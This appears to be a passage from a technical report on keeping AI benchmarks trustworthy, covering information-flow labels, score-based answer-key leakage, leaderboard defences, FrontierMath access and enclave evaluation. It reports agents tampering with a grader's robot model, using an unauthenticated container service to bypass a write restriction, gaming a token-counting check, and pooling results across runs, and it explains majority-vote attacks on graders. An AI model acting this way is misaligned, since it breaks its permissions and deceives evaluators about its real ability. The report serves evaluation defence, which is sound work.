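These defences fit the judge much better. The evaluator uses a judge to read submissions that may contain instructions, just as a user has an assistant read emails from strangers. Following CaMeL, the evaluator could fix the grading steps in advance and have a model without tools answer one narrow question about the submission at a time. The submission could still mislead the model about a particular answer, but it couldn't cause a question to be skipped or change how the score is calculated from the answers.

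### Where the labels stop helping

Labels work well for ordinary programs because a tool can follow each value through the code. A tool can trace much less in a language model, because the output may depend on any text the model has read, trusted or not (*AgentSecBench*, 2026). The cautious rule is to label the output as though it depended on all of that text.

In an evaluation, this rule makes a small leak look like a total one. Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains one of the 109 expected values in the ABS task, ignores the value and builds the feature properly. Its whole patch still counts as derived from hidden data. That label is correct in that the patch could depend on the leak, but to find out whether it does, the evaluator has to read the work or rerun the task with the page blocked.

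Labels can also be wrong from the start. MITRE's guarantee holds only "to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned", and an answer file mislabelled as public will pass every check. BenchShield reduces this risk by reporting missing or conflicting labels as gaps and by having models look for answers in files labelled as harmless. But those models make mistakes, and their results varied somewhat between runs.

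Some channels are missing from the information-flow model. In a SkillsBench task, an agent couldn't write to the folder that held the graded output. It discovered that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and had the service place a file in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the agent scored zero. No analysis of the task's files could have found this route, because the service belongs to the sandbox provider and appears in none of them. The provider has to close the route by making the service unreachable from inside the container or requiring authentication.

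Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. BenchShield records network use from the text of the agent's commands, so it misses connections that programs open directly. Houlamy and colleagues leave hardware timing out of their design, as Denning left out the load on the machine.

It can also be unclear who caused a flow. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to write a program to plan a two-legged robot's movements. The submitted program altered the grader's description of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent had edited only its own files, and the grader made the change when it ran the submission. Under the rules for recorded events, the agent had done nothing wrong. A model reviewer identified the tampering from the code and from an earlier revision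 in which the agent had fixed the code that located the robot file. Running the submission where it couldn't write to the grader's copy of the description would have prevented the change.

If a model memorised an answer in training, the leak happened before the first phase that BenchShield models, and the answer crosses no boundary during the test. Both conditions would still hold, because changing the key wouldn't change what the agent sees and the verdict would depend only on the submission.

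A flow rule also can't establish whether a test measures the intended skill. MITRE's report defines integrity as keeping to a set standard, however good or bad that standard is. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages of making a system secure, starting with finding out what its users need. They regard only the last stage, the proof, as purely mathematical. BenchShield can record semantic adequacy as a question for a reviewer, but its formal model can't be used to answer it. The submission that passed the token-counting task by listing millions of numbers broke no flow rule, because no hidden answer had leaked and the file was a permitted submission.

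## How much does a score give away about the answers?

When evaluators release a test score, they knowingly reveal a very small amount of information about the answer key. But someone who can submit many times and see every score can raise their result a long way without getting any better at the task.

### Bits per score

If a test has *n* yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports how many answers were right, the score has *n* + 1 possible values. It therefore carries at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. For 1,000 questions, that is about 10 bits, while the answer key holds up to 1,000. Reporting only pass or fail reveals at most one bit.

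A patient participant can still extract the whole key. On a test of *n* yes/no questions, they first answer "no" to everything and note the score, then change one answer at a time to "yes". If the score rises, "yes" is right. After *n* submissions they know all but one answer and can work out the last from the first score, so submission *n* + 1 scores 100%. Cleverer strategies are faster, but each score reveals at most about 10 bits on a 1,000-question test, so none can guarantee the full key in fewer than 101 submissions.

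### Scoring 71% with random guesses

A participant who only wants a better score can submit *k* sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below one half, they reverse every answer in it, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. For each question, they then take the majority answer across all the sets.

The number of right answers in a random set typically misses *n*/2 by a little, and the average distance is about √(*n*/(2π)). For 1,000 questions that is 12.6. After the reversals every miss is in the right direction, so each set is right on a given question with probability

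*p* = 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*)

which is 51.3% for 1,000 questions. Count each right vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The sum of *k* votes has a mean of *k*(2*p* − 1) = *k*√(2/(π*n*)) and a standard deviation of about √*k*. The majority is right when the sum is positive, so dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

expected accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

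| Random submissions | Accuracy on the same 1,000 questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

While the gain is small, it is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π. Four times as many submissions double it, and four times as many questions halve it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of this attack that discards the worse half of the submissions instead of reversing them, so it needs about twice as many. They tried it on 12,000 random labels. A simulated leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of these, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The reported score improved steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

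### Rounding and submission limits

The competition site Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often participants could submit, and rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that rounding doesn't stop the attack unless the steps are larger than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. This is the size of the chance differences the attack uses. For 1,000 questions it is 3.2 percentage points, which is too coarse to separate most competing models.

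Submission limits work better. Cutting *k* from 100 to 10 submissions reduces the gain from 10 points to 3. But a participant with ten accounts can still make 100 submissions.

### The Ladder

In Blum and Hardt's method, the leaderboard shows a participant's new score only if it beats their best so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It rounds each new score it shows to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of one point, a participant whose best is 51% and who then gets 51.3% sees 51% again.

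The proof counts the different histories of scores a participant could see. With a margin of 0.05, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A short message could therefore record the whole history by listing which submissions improved the score and to what value. If that message takes at most *B* bits, there are at most 2^*B* possible histories. A standard bound limits the chance that a submission fixed in advance gets a misleading score, and adding up these chances over all the histories gives a limit that holds whatever the participant does. The resulting error grows at most like (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) under the attack on exact scores.

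The guarantee is deliberately limited to the best score so far because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² submissions when each may depend on earlier replies.

The guarantee is also weak for tests of ordinary size. With 1,000 questions, 500 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 35 percentage points even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better in their simulation, which used a version that sets its own margin and an attack adapted to that version. The error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of an equal number of random submissions. For 1,000 questions and 500 submissions, that is about 5 points, compared with 21 for the attack on exact scores.

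Multiple accounts are a problem here too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that has one ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant, so it doesn't depend on who owns which account.

### The reusable holdout

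*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers a researcher who explores one dataset freely and checks the findings on a second, the holdout set. If the researcher uses the result of one check to choose the next analysis, the holdout set is no longer independent of that analysis.

They show the effect with a common procedure and no intent to cheat. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records, and 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the holdout set was more than 63%.

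Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the researcher and the holdout set. For each statistic, such as a model's accuracy, the program compares the values on the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value, so the researcher learns only that the two sets agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with added noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

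The noise provides differential privacy, so changing any single record barely changes the probability of any reply. A researcher who learns almost nothing about individual records can't fit a model to them. According to *The reusable holdout*, the replies stay accurate until the number of queries is exponentially large in the size of the holdout set, or the number of failed checks approaches the square of that size.

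In the experiment, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold the team had chosen. The team used looser settings than the proof requires. For 500 queries and a tolerance of 5 points, the constants in the proof require millions of records. Most benchmarks are too small for the guarantee to be useful, though Thresholdout is still a sensible design for them.

A benchmark's maintainers could use this method by publishing half of the questions and making the rest accessible only through the program. The proof requires only an initial estimate to check, so a developer could also state the score it expects and have the evaluator confirm or correct it.

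### A final unseen set

Kaggle also keeps part of each test set for a final ranking after the competition closes. Nobody has seen a score from that part, so ordinary statistics apply. With 1,000 unseen questions, a single submission's score is within 4.3 points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. For 500 submissions to all fall within the margin with the same probability, the margin is 7 points.

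These guarantees are much better than the Ladder's 35 points, and they need no special software. But the set is unseen only the first time it is used, because once the host publishes the final scores, participants can use them to choose their next models.

### Whether it happens in practice

Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The 50 leading submissions scored slightly worse on the 3,600 public items than on the 8,400 private ones. Overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When they recomputed the leaderboard with the Ladder, the ranking barely changed. They suggest that participants mostly use a leaderboard to see whether a new model clearly beats their last one, so in effect they follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

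The competition wasn't a severe test, though, because the teams averaged only nine submissions each. On a yes-or-no test with 3,600 items, even a deliberate attack with nine random submissions would gain less than 2 points.

Choosing the best of several models also inflates a score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the top scorer. If a lab did this on a fixed test of 1,000 questions, with 27 variants that each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 82.5% on average. Related models make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Picking one of 27 reveals fewer than five bits of information about the answer key, which helps explain why ordinary selection inflates scores much less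 than the majority attack.

### Agents that query the grader

An agent that can call a grader from a script could make 500 submissions in minutes if each one is quick to score. Even if the agent doesn't plan an attack, any search that keeps whatever raises the score will gradually fit the answer key as well as the task.

Limiting queries per run may not be enough, because separate runs can pool what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did through the package mirror. This is the same as the multiple-accounts problem, so the evaluator should count queries across all runs of a model. A safer design lets agents query a development set as often as they like, then grades the final submission once on questions that no run has queried.

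Training on a grader's output reveals far more than a leaderboard does, because a leaderboard reports one total while a training run normally receives a separate reward for each task. On a yes-or-no test, a single pass through the questions would reveal the whole answer key. The reward for a programming task reveals much less about the right solution, but over many passes training reinforces whatever happened to succeed, including hard-coded values. With that many rewards, tracking how many bits leak does not protect the test, so the test questions have to stay out of training altogether.

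### FrontierMath and OpenAI

None of these defences work if the developer already has the answer key. The best-known case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, so many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before that announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training, in a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

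Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, a company with the answer key can score its own models as often as it likes, with no Ladder or submission limit. Epoch AI therefore withholds some material. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how the private problems in the benchmark's first version were divided. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

| Part | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has the problem only | OpenAI has neither |
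|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

If OpenAI's models had benefited from the solutions, they should do better where the company has them.

| Model and part | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", and Epoch AI found neither GPT-5.4 Pro difference statistically significant. That is reassuring, but the comparison can't detect much. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, so substantial inflation could go unnoticed. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide some of the effect of a leak. Comparing these gaps with those for other companies'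 models would help, since those companies have neither set of solutions.

Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It has 338 problems, 12 of them public. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still lists OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset. The corrections may offer another check on old results, because a model that gave the same wrong answer as the original key may well have seen that key.

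The question now matters less for Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. A model with that score on the full set must have solved nearly all the held-out problems too.

### Tests that don't keep a key

Some evaluators avoid having to guard an answer key for years. First Proof (2026) uses ten new research problems for each round. In October, five systems had up to 24 hours each, thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions, and the organisers published everything less than a week later. Because each set is used only once, nobody can adapt to it. But ten problems give an imprecise score, and every round needs new problems and reviewers.

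Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* has no answer key yet, because its 68 problems were unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof language Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and four other systems solved none. A system could query the checker any number of times and learn only whether its own proof was valid. A proof might still turn out to exist in the literature, and a problem can't be reused once its solution is published.

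Epoch AI sells access to the grading programs for another set of open problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page for that set, it offers all buyers the same terms and never grants exclusive access, so no developer can buy the kind of advantage OpenAI has on the original benchmark.

### Evaluation in secure hardware

When an evaluator sends private test questions to a developer's servers, the developer could read and store them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers for this reason. That works only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

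Trask and colleagues tested a way to keep both a benchmark's questions and a model's weights secret. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Its private prompts cover subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and include a reserve that no model has processed. The prompt writers worked under non-disclosure agreements. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the test on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

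They used a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which lets outsiders check the software before they send any data. The evaluation then has five steps:

1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint.
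3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and evaluation code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide sections, if the software confirms that those sections call only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it.

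An earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used the small, public GPT-2 model and five rows of data. As far as Trask and colleagues know, the new pilot is the first to protect one organisation's proprietary leading-class model and another's closed benchmark at the same time. Encryption added less than 5% computing overhead. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware.

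The pilot protected the questions less well than the design is meant to. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the fingerprint. The team also couldn't rebuild Gemini from open-source parts, so some of Google's code wasn't inspected, and outsiders couldn't reproduce every software build. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot's setup makes an accidental leak into training data much less likely, but an evaluator would still have had to trust Google.

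Larger models are harder to protect in this way because they run on many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that trusted output from one chip may give auditors too little information about such a system. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters.

They also speculate that an enclave could catch a model that tampers with its own harness, because the fingerprint would no longer match. This seems doubtful for changes made during a run, since the chip takes the fingerprint when the software loads.

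The score still leaves the enclave. A developer who could rerun the test and see every total could use the majority attack without reading any questions. The evaluator can prevent this by approving a limited number of runs and having the enclave send the results only to the evaluator.
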